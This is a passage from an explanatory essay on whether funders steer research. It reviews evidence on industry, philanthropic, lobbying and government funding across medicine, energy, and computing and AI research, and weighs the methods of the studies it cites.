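This is good evidence that a funder's incentives change which research gets done. Companies steer their own researchers directly, because staff work on whichever drugs the company picks. A university oncologist who wants to study prevention can apply to the National Cancer Institute instead of to a company, but a registry of trials doesn't record whether she gave up and changed topic. Even with public money, she depends partly on what companies have chosen to develop, because many publicly funded trials test new uses for existing drugs.

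### What companies leave out

A company has little reason to find out whether patients could manage with less of its drug. *Independent cancer research in low- and middle-income countries* cites the SONIA trial as an example of publicly funded research on such a question. In the trial, doctors treating one type of advanced breast cancer saved an expensive class of drug for the second round of treatment instead of using it in the first. This controlled the disease for just as long and cost much less.

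Companies also tend to avoid comparisons they might lose. In a 2006 overview of clinical trials, most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product from the same company or a different dose of the same drug, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. A doctor choosing between two companies' drugs would learn little from those trials.

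In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases up to September 2017 for studies, in any field, of how companies influence the questions researchers ask. They found 36 articles. According to the University of Sydney (2018), nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour products, processes and activities they can sell. Seven used internal company documents, and ten used surveys or interviews.

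Alice Fabbri, who led the review, told Research Career that medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, while food companies fund more research on single nutrients than on whole diets. A company can more easily advertise and sell a product with an added nutrient than a habit of eating more vegetables.

Thirty-six articles is a small number for such a broad question, and most are weak evidence of cause. The 19 comparisons didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't show whether funders changed what researchers studied or chose researchers who were already studying those topics. An earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues can't show this either. It found that 40% of projects funded by food companies were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food.

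The internal documents are better evidence of steering because they can show that a company planned to shift a field's attention and how it tried to do so. But such documents often come out through lawsuits, so they probably overrepresent companies with something to hide. The surveys and interviews depend on researchers noticing that someone has influenced them. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* raises this objection to the wider literature, in which some studies find that industry ties skew academic research and others find no significant effect.

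### Do donors fill gaps?

A foundation doesn't have to sell a product or win an election, so it could pay for research that companies and governments neglect. To see whether donors do this, Murray compared federal funding for academic research in 2008 with individual gifts of more than $10 million for university science between 2005 and 2011 (*Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, 2013).

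| Field | Share of federal funding | Share of large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Medicine was already the best-funded field, and donors favoured it even more than the government did. Murray concludes that most donors add to well-funded fields instead of filling gaps. She also classes 73% of the gift money and 56% of federal money as translational, meaning that it supports work close to practical use. But she counts all medicine, engineering and energy research as translational, so the difference partly reflects donors' preference for medicine.

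Gifts could noticeably change medicine's share of research funding. At the 50 universities that spend most on research, Murray attributes almost 30% of research spending to philanthropy and about 60% to the federal government. If all the philanthropic money were divided among fields the way the large gifts are, medicine would get 42% of combined federal and philanthropic funding instead of 35%. The real effect is probably smaller, because much of that 30% comes from universities' own funds.

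In 2007 the industrialist David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 million for cancer research. MIT had run a cancer centre since 1969, and scientists at the new Koch Institute also held more than 100 grants from the NIH and foundations. Koch was therefore funding a subject that MIT already studied. But half of the money went towards a building where biologists and engineers would work side by side, which the NIH was also encouraging. Some of them may have taken up problems there that they wouldn't have tried in separate departments.

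Some donors do fill gaps, though broad funding categories can hide those gaps. Murray's table would count a gift for malaria research as medicine, yet governments had spent little on malaria before the Gates Foundation greatly increased total spending on it. Murray's other main medical example is research on human embryonic stem cells. In 2001 the Bush administration restricted federal funding for this research but not private funding. Harvard scientists went to wealthy donors, who gave more than $40 million in under two years.

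The scientists funded by the Harvard donors already wanted to work on stem cells and went looking for someone to pay, so the donors didn't steer them. The donors still affected the field's direction, because without them some of those scientists would have had to do less of this work or stop. Donors could keep this line of research going just by choosing to fund scientists who already wanted to do it.

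### Giving close to home

*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses the tax forms of American nonprofit organisations to track 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to universities and research institutions between 2010 and 2019. It estimates that such grants had reached $30 billion a year, comparable to what the NIH gives. That comparison overstates philanthropy's support for research, because donors earmark only 30–40% of what they give universities for research, and the rest can pay for things such as scholarships and buildings. However, the data leave out gifts from individuals and from foundations that filed on paper.

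Donors prefer institutions near them. They made 35% of their grants, and gave 49% of their money, within their own state, whereas about 5% of grants would have stayed in state if location made no difference. Research grants were less local, with 24% of grants and 35% of the money staying in state. Even 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance science gave an average of 30% of their funds within their own states.

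Donors also tend to keep giving to the same institutions. In 69% of cases, a donor that supported an institution one year supported it again the next. After seven years of continuous support, the chance of another year was nearly 90%. The typical donation hardly changed over that time.

These habits suggest that many donors choose an institution before they choose a problem, and this is closer to selection than to steering. A Nebraska foundation that gives to the University of Nebraska every year probably strengthens whatever the university already does well. But the tax data show only which institution received the money, not which laboratory or topic. A foundation could give to the same university for ten years and switch from heart disease to dementia halfway through, and Shekhtman and colleagues would record an unbroken relationship.

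Shekhtman and colleagues point out that repeated gifts can also give scientists the security to start long projects. However, Manso's model implies that scientists have less incentive to explore when renewal is only likely than when it is promised.

### Who paid for CRISPR

Funders can also divide up the work within a single subject. Some bacteria use CRISPR as part of their immune system, with stored fragments of viral DNA helping them recognise a virus and cut it up. In 2012 researchers turned it into a tool for editing genes. In *Funding CRISPR*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues (2022) analysed the wording of CRISPR papers that acknowledged support from four large US government agencies and four foundations.

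Government agencies funded papers across the whole range of topics. Papers funded by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy often dealt with the bacterial immune system as well as gene editing. Those funded by the NIH and the Department of Defense focused more on gene-editing technology and its use as a laboratory tool. Three of the foundations (Gates, Burroughs Wellcome and Welch) concentrated on gene-editing technology.

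The fourth foundation, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, had a profile like the NIH's. The institute awards money by open competition on scientific merit, whereas Gates and Burroughs Wellcome aim to solve particular problems. This gives some support to the idea that the terms on which money is given matter more than its source, though one foundation is limited evidence.

The three technology-minded foundations appeared in at most 370 papers, compared with 6,218 for the NIH, so they can't have set the direction of CRISPR research as a whole, but they may have mattered more in particular laboratories. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also mapped the funders of highly cited papers at the University of California and at a group made up of Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute, a research centre that works with both. In the Harvard group, many foundations clustered around the work of Feng Zhang,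 who was developing new enzymes for gene editing.

A few scientists account for much of the pattern on the government side too. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, was an author of 31 of the University of California's 59 highly cited papers on the bacterial system. She also worked at a Department of Energy laboratory, which helps explain why that department appears to favour basic biology. Funders seem to have backed people who already had strong research programmes, more than they steered what those people studied. But Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues worked from acknowledgements, which list every funder of a paper but don't show what difference each one's money made. A foundation grant might have paid for Zhang's most ambitious experiments or for work the NIH would have funded anyway.

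### Patients' groups and public money

Private groups can also influence which diseases the government pays to study. In the 1980s and 1990s, organisations for people with a particular disease gained influence in American politics. Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that these groups won money for their own diseases and changed how policymakers divided funds among all diseases. The groups encouraged comparisons between diseases using common measures, and changed ideas about whom the funding was meant to benefit.

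Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, studied how lobbying influences the NIH, which makes its own grant decisions. The study covered 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, according to NYU Stern, where Hegde works. Lobbying was associated with more "soft earmarks", passages in congressional documents that encourage the NIH to support research on a disease without requiring it. Hegde told The Wall Street Journal that the NIH has to pay attention to these passages because Congress controls its budget. *Nature* reported that lobbying helped to raise new NIH funding for rare diseases by 3–15% a year.

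Hegde and Sampat found that groups lobbied more for diseases that did more harm, and that lobbying was more likely to go with a change in funding where the scientific opportunities were better. Lobbyists may therefore have been telling Congress something useful. This is some reassurance for critics who worry that lobbying steers money to the diseases with the best-connected patients rather than the greatest need. But a disease with few patients, or with patients too ill or too poor to organise, could still lose out to one with a similar burden and a well-run association.

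The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from other causes. A promising discovery could encourage patients to lobby and scientists to apply for grants at the same time, and funding would rise even if the lobbying had no effect.

If lobbying does work, a private group has steered a public funder, but it may not have changed what any scientist works on, because the extra money may go to people who already study the disease. Some of the increase may only reflect relabelling, since Hegde and Sampat measured funding for each disease with a keyword search, though they checked the results against the NIH's own figures for 33 diseases.

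Disease groups sometimes lobby together instead of competing. In April 2025, 446 organisations, including universities, scientific societies and many disease groups, signed the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research's *FY 2026 Recommendation* (2025), a letter asking Congress to invest in the NIH as a whole. A larger total budget could help every disease without changing any disease's share.

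## Energy research paid for by governments and fuel companies

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and within months the world price had roughly quadrupled. The federal government responded by spending much more on energy research. Between 1961 and 2008 it spent about $172 billion on energy R&D, in 2005 prices, nearly a quarter of it from 1974 to 1980. Then oil became cheap again and the budgets shrank. Energy's share of all American R&D, public and private, fell from 10% in 1980 to 2% by the mid-2000s, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*.

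Margolis and Kammen (1999), in *Evidence of under-investment in energy R&D in the United States*, found a close correlation between R&D spending and patents, both in energy and across the economy. But oil prices could have influenced both spending and patents in energy. When oil is expensive, governments have a reason to fund solar cells, and inventors have a reason to work on them even without a grant, since buyers will pay more for a substitute. Both reasons weaken when oil gets cheap, so the correlation can't show how many inventors changed what they worked on because of the funding.

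Geothermal energy is a better test because private investors put little money into it for decades, even as oil prices rose and fell several times. Governments paid for nearly all the early work on next-generation geothermal power from the 1970s to the 2010s, according to the International Energy Agency's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). Without public funding, the field would probably have been far smaller, although nobody knows what its engineers would have studied instead.

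Companies now spend about three times as much on energy research as governments do. The IEA puts corporate spending at $160 billion in 2024, up 1% on the year before, and public spending at an estimated $55 billion in 2025, down 2%. Public spending also fell in 2024, but the 2023 peak was partly an accounting effect, because the European Union counted $9 billion of awards for demonstration projects in that year, according to Enlit, an energy industry events organiser. Public and corporate money are also hard to separate, because state-owned companies supply a significant share of China's public total, according to the IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress*.

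The IEA's member governments spend about 0.05% of GDP on energy research, down from about 0.1% after the oil shocks. The US federal energy R&D budget fell by 8% in 2025, and the government paused or cancelled some spending it had already budgeted. Some researchers and project developers ran short of funds, and others turned to different markets.

### University centres with oil and gas donors

The fossil fuel industry has given universities more than $1 billion since 2010, according to the campaign group CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026). That is tiny compared with corporate spending on energy R&D, but such funding could matter a great deal to a small policy centre.

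*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) covers 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. These centres publish reports for policymakers, mostly without peer review. The researchers looked up each centre's main donors in public sources and found especially large gifts from oil and gas companies at Columbia, MIT and Stanford. They then ran 1,168,194 sentences through VADER, a program that scores how positive a text sounds.

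Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. Their tone on gas matched that of the American Gas Association, which promotes gas. Centres that depended less on fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The heavily funded centres also wrote more positively when they mentioned their donors.

Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, also at Columbia, published a detailed reply, *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They gave VADER the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." It scored 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1, which counts as strongly positive.

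VADER takes no account of what the writer is happy about. It looks up each word in a dictionary of scores, adds them to get a total *S*, and converts the total:

score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15).

Here "happy" scores 2.7 and "natural" scores 1.5, so *S* is 4.2. A sentence in which "natural" is the only scored word still gets 0.36, which is why VADER rated the plain statement that roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating as positive. Unless Almond and colleagues corrected for this, the word "natural" raised the scores for gas relative to those for solar and wind power at every centre.

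That weakens the finding that fossil-funded centres prefer gas to renewables. It weakens the comparison between centres less, because gas had the same head start at all of them, and the centres less dependent on fossil funding still favoured solar over gas.

Bordoff and Heal also gave ChatGPT the 1,556 passages about natural gas from the Columbia centre's reports. It rated 24% of them as positive, compared with 68% for VADER. About a third of the passages were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than full sentences. But this recount covered only one centre, and the gap between the two groups would remain if the other centres' scores fell by as much. A result for oil fits less well with the idea that donors buy praise. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal point out that the centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more favourable towards oil, which earns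 most of these donors far more than gas does.

They also object that the centres study different things. Columbia's writes about markets and geopolitics, such as Russia's gas exports to Europe, while many of the comparison centres concentrate on climate and sustainability. The centres' reports could therefore differ in tone even if every author had the same opinion of gas. But a difference in subject is itself a difference in research direction. If oil money led a centre to study gas markets instead of methane leaks, that would matter more than any effect on the tone of its reports.

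The comparison can't show whether company money changed what the centres studied, because companies may have given to centres that already studied gas markets. A researcher would have to compare each centre's topics before and after its first large gift, and centres seldom publish the dates and amounts of gifts. Only 23% of the reports from Columbia, MIT and Stanford between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged a funder.

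The Columbia centre treats most contributions as general gifts and decides how to use them, according to *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025). A donor on those terms can't assign a topic, but it can stop giving. Until then, its money helps the centre publish more on the topics the centre already studies.

### What else researchers know about fuel companies and universities

Few people have studied whether this money changes what researchers work on. Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, searched for English-language work on the industry's ties to universities and found 35 publications from 2003 to 2023. Fourteen were academic, and the other 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and university staff. Most of the academic work criticised or mapped these ties. Only three publications evaluated the consequences of the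 ties, including one by Almond and colleagues.

None of the three studies followed researchers' topics before and after they took the money. One of them, Shireen Barday's study of law journals, includes good evidence of steering in individual cases. In the 1990s, when Exxon was appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it paid a Harvard professor to write about why such damages were inappropriate. Another professor said Exxon had called to ask whether he could get something on the subject into a respectable journal. Exxon had the topic before it looked for an author. Barday also found that company-funded articles opposed punitive damages, while articles with university or government funding mostly defended them, but this could be because companies funded authors who already opposed such damages.

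In the third study, on how people enter the field, Al-Saleh and Vora interviewed students at the Qatar campus of Texas A&M University. The students said they heard a lot about sustainability while the university encouraged them to major in petroleum engineering and take jobs in the industry.

Hiltner and colleagues also describe a count by the anthropologist Bret Gustafson, who looked at 82 publications from industry-sponsored centres at Rice and Oxford. Seventy-four dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five with renewable energy. Without a comparison to similar centres with other funders, it is hard to know how unusual that is.

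Public research money in Alberta, an oil-producing Canadian province, favoured much the same problems as the oil companies did. By Laurie Adkin's figures, 52% of federally funded energy and environmental scientists at the universities of Alberta and Calgary did research related to fossil fuels, while 15% worked on renewable energy, biofuels or energy efficiency. Adkin attributes the focus on fossil fuels to the industry's influence on government priorities. If she is right, a comparison of government and company grants in Alberta could find no difference even though the industry had shaped both.

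Some of the fossil fuel research in these counts is about carbon capture, which aims to trap carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. Critics worry that this research, even when sound, acts much like industrial distraction by drawing attention to one remedy and away from burning less fuel. Topic counts can't show whether the critics are right either, since a government worried about emissions might also fund carbon capture.

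### ARPA-E and its programme directors

The US Department of Energy awards grants on very different terms, which allows a partial test of whether the terms matter when the funder stays the same. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA, began work in 2009. ARPA-E hires technical experts for short periods as programme directors. They write the calls for proposals, choose the projects and check progress against milestones, and they can change or end a grant if the work goes badly.

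ARPA-E looks for "white space", meaning technical problems that other funders overlook. The US Department of Energy's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) plans its funding around the expected development of existing technologies. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compared the start-ups that each funded in 2010. Nine of ARPA-E's 25 worked on energy storage, compared with only 6% of all clean technology start-ups. A fifth of all clean technology start-ups worked on solar panels, but ARPA-E funded just one solar company, compared with EERE's eight.

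Two funding calls for batteries explain much of ARPA-E's emphasis on storage. The rejected applicants were also concentrated in storage, so the calls may mainly have attracted companies that already worked on it. But Goldstein and colleagues used 2017 websites to classify some companies, so a company that moved into batteries to win a grant could look as if it had always made them.

After 2010, start-ups funded by ARPA-E filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2), after adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Start-ups with EERE grants had no such advantage, so public money alone doesn't explain the difference. The rejected applicants had no advantage either, although ARPA-E had publicly encouraged them, which suggests that they were among the better applicants.

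*Startups supported by ARPA-E were more innovative than others*, by Goldstein and colleagues, gives some support to the view that the terms of funding matter, but ARPA-E's directors may simply have been good at spotting inventive companies. They rely heavily on their own judgment, which a statistical model can't reproduce. They could also have raised the number of patents just by telling grant holders to file more. The paper cites research in which ARPA-E projects led to more patents than similar projects funded by the Department of Energy's other offices, with no loss of scientific publications.

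The commercial results were less impressive. ARPA-E's start-ups were no more likely than similar companies to survive, be bought or go public, and any advantage in raising venture capital was too small to detect with only 25 companies. Rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as comparable start-ups. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and its grants help the winners catch up. The study is less useful for testing Manso's theory that a threat to end funding early discourages exploration, because a count of patents doesn't distinguish bold projects from safe ones.

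### Firms just above and just below the cut-off

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, had a better way to separate the effect of a grant from the choice of who gets it. She studied the Department of Energy's share of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which gives small companies a first grant of up to $150,000 and lets the winners apply for a second of up to $1 million.

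Government officials choose the topic of each funding competition. Topics have included solar-powered desalination and getting more oil out of tar sands, so the same programme pays for both clean energy and fossil fuels. On average, 11 companies compete for fewer than two awards. Officials rank the companies without knowing how many will win, and a separate office then sets the cut-off, so comparing the companies on either side of it gives a natural experiment.

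The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an early version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). It also led to higher revenue and many more patents, with extra weight given to patents that later ones cited. The effects were larger for companies that were short of cash. Howell thinks the money itself matters more than any signal of quality that the award sends to investors.

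Goldstein and colleagues found that SBIR winners patented at about half the rate of other clean technology start-ups. This is compatible with the finding that winning makes companies patent more than they otherwise would, because companies that apply to SBIR may patent less than other start-ups to begin with. Comparing winners only with start-ups in general could therefore make the grants look useless.

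Even so, Howell's results can't show that the grants changed which problems companies chose, because the winners and losers in each competition had all proposed work on the same topic. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), a report for the department, she notes that she couldn't observe how companies used the money or what technologies their patents covered. If the patents were mostly on the topics officials had named, the programme shifted the field's output by helping selected companies do more, without persuading any to switch topics.

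The second grant was much larger but had little measurable effect beyond some additional patents. Nearly 40% of the first-round winners didn't apply for it, and these were disproportionately companies that had raised venture capital. Howell blames the rules in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* (2022), a summary of her research. To qualify, a company couldn't change its business strategy or let investors own more than half of it. These rules therefore discouraged some of the more promising companies from applying.

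Howell and other economists later compared two kinds of SBIR competition at the US Air Force. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified in detail the technology it wanted. In open ones, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made companies more likely to raise venture capital, patent and see the military adopt their technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. The open competitions attracted different companies, but they also had better results among companies that entered both kinds. Grants can also work well when officials choose the topics, as the Department of Energy did for its successful first-round grants.

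## Computing research from military grants to company laboratories

The US government founded the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the model for ARPA-E, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. During the 1960s ARPA influenced the science and technology of computing more than any other government agency, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, was computing's main military funder, and it changed the terms of its funding over time. Companies have since taken over much of the research in one branch of computing, artificial intelligence (AI).

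### ARPA's computing office

ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962, after President Kennedy called for better military command and control systems. The office's first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, had a broader aim. He wanted people to work with computers interactively, as an aid to thinking, instead of using them only for large calculations.

IPTO's managers chose projects without sending proposals to outside scientists for review. A manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the heads of IPTO and ARPA. The office gave block grants and contracts lasting several years, mostly to large teams at a few universities, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Robert Taylor, who became director in 1966, couldn't remember ever funding a single person's work. Directors picked their own successors, so the office kept pursuing Licklider's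 interest in interactive computing long after he left in 1964.

MIT received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 for Project MAC, a prominent IPTO programme. Its researchers built time-sharing systems, in which one computer switches between many users so fast that each seems to have the whole machine. Licklider chose MIT because people there were already working on AI, computer-aided design and programming languages, so this was selection. But IPTO also approached researchers with projects it had in mind. The historians Roland and Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project, describe managers calling researchers to ask if they would like to do a project for ARPA. That could easily be steering, although managers who knew the field well would probably have called people whose interests were already close to their own.

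ARPA's effect on what companies did is easier to see. IBM was unwilling to modify its machines for Project MAC, so MIT bought from General Electric. The project's early results then convinced IBM and other manufacturers that they had to develop time-sharing too.

AI offers a rare comparison of how companies and government funded the same field. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s. They cut them back and turned to practical topics such as speech recognition when they realised that fundamental research might not lead to a product for more than a decade, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). ARPA kept funding fundamental work. Nelson and Arrow would have predicted this difference, though the government also lost patience with some topics, including machine translation.

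Much of the field's growth came from newcomers. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995, and from 1973 federal agencies paid for roughly 70% of university research in the subject. ARPA's long contracts gave students reliable funding until they finished. Because the agency concentrated its funding on a few universities, most of these students couldn't expect to make careers at them, and they took ARPA's methods into civilian work elsewhere. The growing computer industry was also hiring, so many of them might have entered computing without ARPA, but perhaps not to work on time-sharing or graphics.

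Access to computers mattered as well as money. In the 1950s, researchers at universities without defence work had little computing power. The National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to fix this, and by 1970 it had committed $66 million to campus computing centres. Until then, a physicist's choice of problem could depend on whether a colleague at the same university had a military contract.

### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

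In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US Congress passed *Public Law 91-121*, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after its sponsor, and lasted less than a year in that form. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. It also recommended that NSF provide a larger share of the government's support for basic science.

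Some programme managers expected that they would only have to rewrite project descriptions to stress applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. But the pressure for quick, useful results lasted longer than the original wording. IPTO at first classed all its computing research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half its budget was for "exploratory development", which accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. Much of the basic research moved to NSF.

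IPTO also lost some of its independence. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, George Heilmeier, who came from industry to run DARPA in 1975, chose a colonel he thought he could work with as IPTO's next director instead of letting Licklider, then in his second term, name his successor.

The amendment was not the only cause of this change. The war was reducing research budgets, and after a decade of basic work IPTO had ideas that were ready for large trials. A significant part of its 1972 budget went to two big hardware projects that were already under way, the ILLIAC IV supercomputer and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. A laboratory's funding can also be reclassified from "basic" to "exploratory" without any change in its experiments.

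DARPA kept funding open-ended research even after it became more practical. In 1978 it began a programme on very large scale integrated circuits, which pack many components onto one chip. The programme let researchers publish freely and decide much of the content of their work, and it supported research with only indirect military uses. The Defense Department's other main chip programme at the time required direct military relevance, restricted publication and aimed for gradual improvements to industrial practice. The same department thus funded two quite different kinds of chip research on different terms, which supports the view that terms matter more than source, although the two programmes also had different goals from the start.

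DARPA's programme also provided in-kind support through MOSIS, a service that turned researchers' designs into working chips within 4 to 10 weeks. Before MOSIS, most academics had no economical way to test a new design because few universities could afford their own production lines. The service allowed even academics who had never received a DARPA grant to take up chip design. By 1989, researchers at more than 360 institutions had used it.

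Companies supported some of the least developed ideas in this area. Eleven or twelve of them gave money to a Stanford centre, which spent much of it on students and on faculty starting on topics where they lacked the track record to get DARPA funding. This reverses the usual expectation that governments pay for early work and companies take over later. But the sums were small, and the companies may have wanted to meet the students.

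### Milestones every 12 to 18 months

Two prominent computer scientists, Lazowska and Patterson (2005), complained in *An Endless Frontier Postponed* that DARPA was abandoning the approach that had made it successful. They reported that its funding for university research on information technology had fallen by nearly half in three years. DARPA had also classified more of its programmes, restricted the participation of non-citizens, and introduced "go/no-go" reviews every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to continue or end each project.

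Frequent reviews put uncertain projects at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a six-year project has an 80% chance of passing each review. With reviews every 18 months, it must pass three before it ends, and has a 51% chance of passing them all. Annual reviews raise the number to five and lower the chance to 33%. Researchers who face annual reviews therefore have good reason to propose work that will produce results within a year, as Manso's model of short contracts would predict.

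Other university scientists, quoted in the news report *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005), said that DARPA discouraged exploration by tying its grants to specific "deliverables". Many grants also allowed only graduate students who were American citizens to work on the research, a serious restriction in a field with many foreign researchers. This could have affected the field's direction by limiting who entered it, even if no professor changed topic.

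DARPA kept funding computer science but changed the terms and who did the research. Keckler, a researcher with DARPA grants, said in IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* that the agency still invested heavily in the subject but favoured industry laboratories. He said universities that joined as subcontractors ended up doing more confined and less creative work.

NSF couldn't easily make up the difference. It provided 86% of federal funding for fundamental academic research in information technology in 2004, but its computing directorate could fund only 16% of competitive proposals. Lazowska and Patterson's *Computing Research*, a longer version of their complaint, gives a figure of 8% for NSF's cybersecurity programme. A researcher who lost a DARPA grant might therefore have struggled to continue the same work with civilian money.

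Lazowska and Patterson had an obvious interest in more money for university computer science, and they measured budgets rather than research topics. They described cybersecurity as a pressing problem that was short of money. Patterson also told IEEE Spectrum that chip makers were putting several processors on each chip and that nobody really knew how to write software for them. Both are plausible examples of neglected problems, but two examples can't show how many researchers would have worked on such problems under DARPA's old terms.

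### Companies move into AI research

Lazowska and Patterson worried that nobody would replace DARPA. In AI, companies have replaced it on a large scale, but mostly by funding their own laboratories. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the centre of AI research has moved decisively from universities to private laboratories, which have better access to data, computing power and engineers. In 2024, two researchers at Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with a university scientist for work on proteins.

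Papers posted to the preprint server arXiv reflect the growth of company research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020), which covers papers up to August 2020, found that companies made up about 10% of the organisations taking part in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and to nearly a fifth in early 2020. These last two figures are higher than the first because they count papers rather than participants. For example, a paper by one company and three universities counts as one company paper, but the company is only a quarter of the participants.

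These companies' share had been much higher in the mid-2000s, at almost 60%, when very few AI papers appeared on the server. It fell after 2019 because the number of papers from elsewhere grew rapidly, not because the companies published less. Paper counts therefore don't support a simple account of companies displacing universities. They also give a small theoretical paper the same weight as one describing a system that only a few companies could afford to build.

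Hiring and computing power may have influenced AI more than grants to universities did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites research in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Computing power affected which methods were worth trying. Deep learning, for example, trains layered networks of artificial neurons on large datasets. Researchers worked out many of the ideas behind it between the 1950s and the 1980s, but it became practical only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and graphics processors that chip companies had developed for video games.

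Large technology companies had plenty of data and processors, so they gained more from deep learning than most universities did. But academics also had good reason to adopt it, because it worked. Some of the change in AI's direction would therefore have happened whoever funded the research.

### Do companies study a narrower range of topics?

Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether AI research was narrowing and whether companies had a part in it. They used a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, which gave them several hundred topics. They then measured the diversity of each set of papers in nine ways. One family of measures takes account both of how evenly papers spread across topics and of how different the topics are:

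diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (first share × second share × distance between them).

In this invented example, each laboratory works on only two topics. The distance between topics runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when they rarely appear in the same paper.

| Laboratory's papers | Distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Half on recognising images, half on recognising video | 0.2 | 0.050 |
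| 90% on recognising images, 10% on proving theorems | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Half on recognising images, half on proving theorems | 0.9 | 0.225 |

By most of the measures, diversity in AI as a whole rose after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared papers that had a company author with all other papers, drawing random samples of 1,000 from each group so that the larger group wouldn't look more diverse just because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on all nine measures.

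The result was much weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations, each with at least 75 AI papers, and adjusted for how much each published. Of 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 15 pointed towards companies being narrower, but only five were clearly distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that a few big companies wrote many of the company papers, while the other sample drew on universities all over the world. A group with more members can cover a wider range of research even if each member is just as specialised.

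Some of the narrowest organisations were universities. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were in the same group as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organisations were very uncertain. Three of these four universities were ARPA's favoured centres in the 1960s. Perhaps leading laboratories concentrate on whatever looks most promising, or perhaps the universities closest to the companies share their interests. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

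Companies published relatively more on topics one might expect from their businesses, including recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of graphics processors. Universities and other organisations published relatively more on medical scans, health care, and the legal and ethical effects of AI. Contrary to this pattern, universities specialised more in self-driving vehicles, and companies in adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system.

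Klinger and colleagues classified papers by their authors' employers, not their funding, so a professor with a large Google grant counts as an academic, and a paper by one Google employee and five professors counts as company research. Hiring alone could produce the pattern they found. Suppose 40 of 100 university researchers work on deep learning, and a company hires 20 of those 40. Everyone at the company now works on deep learning, and the share in universities has fallen from 40% to 25%. Company research looks far narrower than university research, but nobody has changed topic and the field's overall mix is the same. To find out whether companies change the mix, researchers would have to follow people before and after they were hired, and see who took their old jobs.

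### Papers that acknowledge company money

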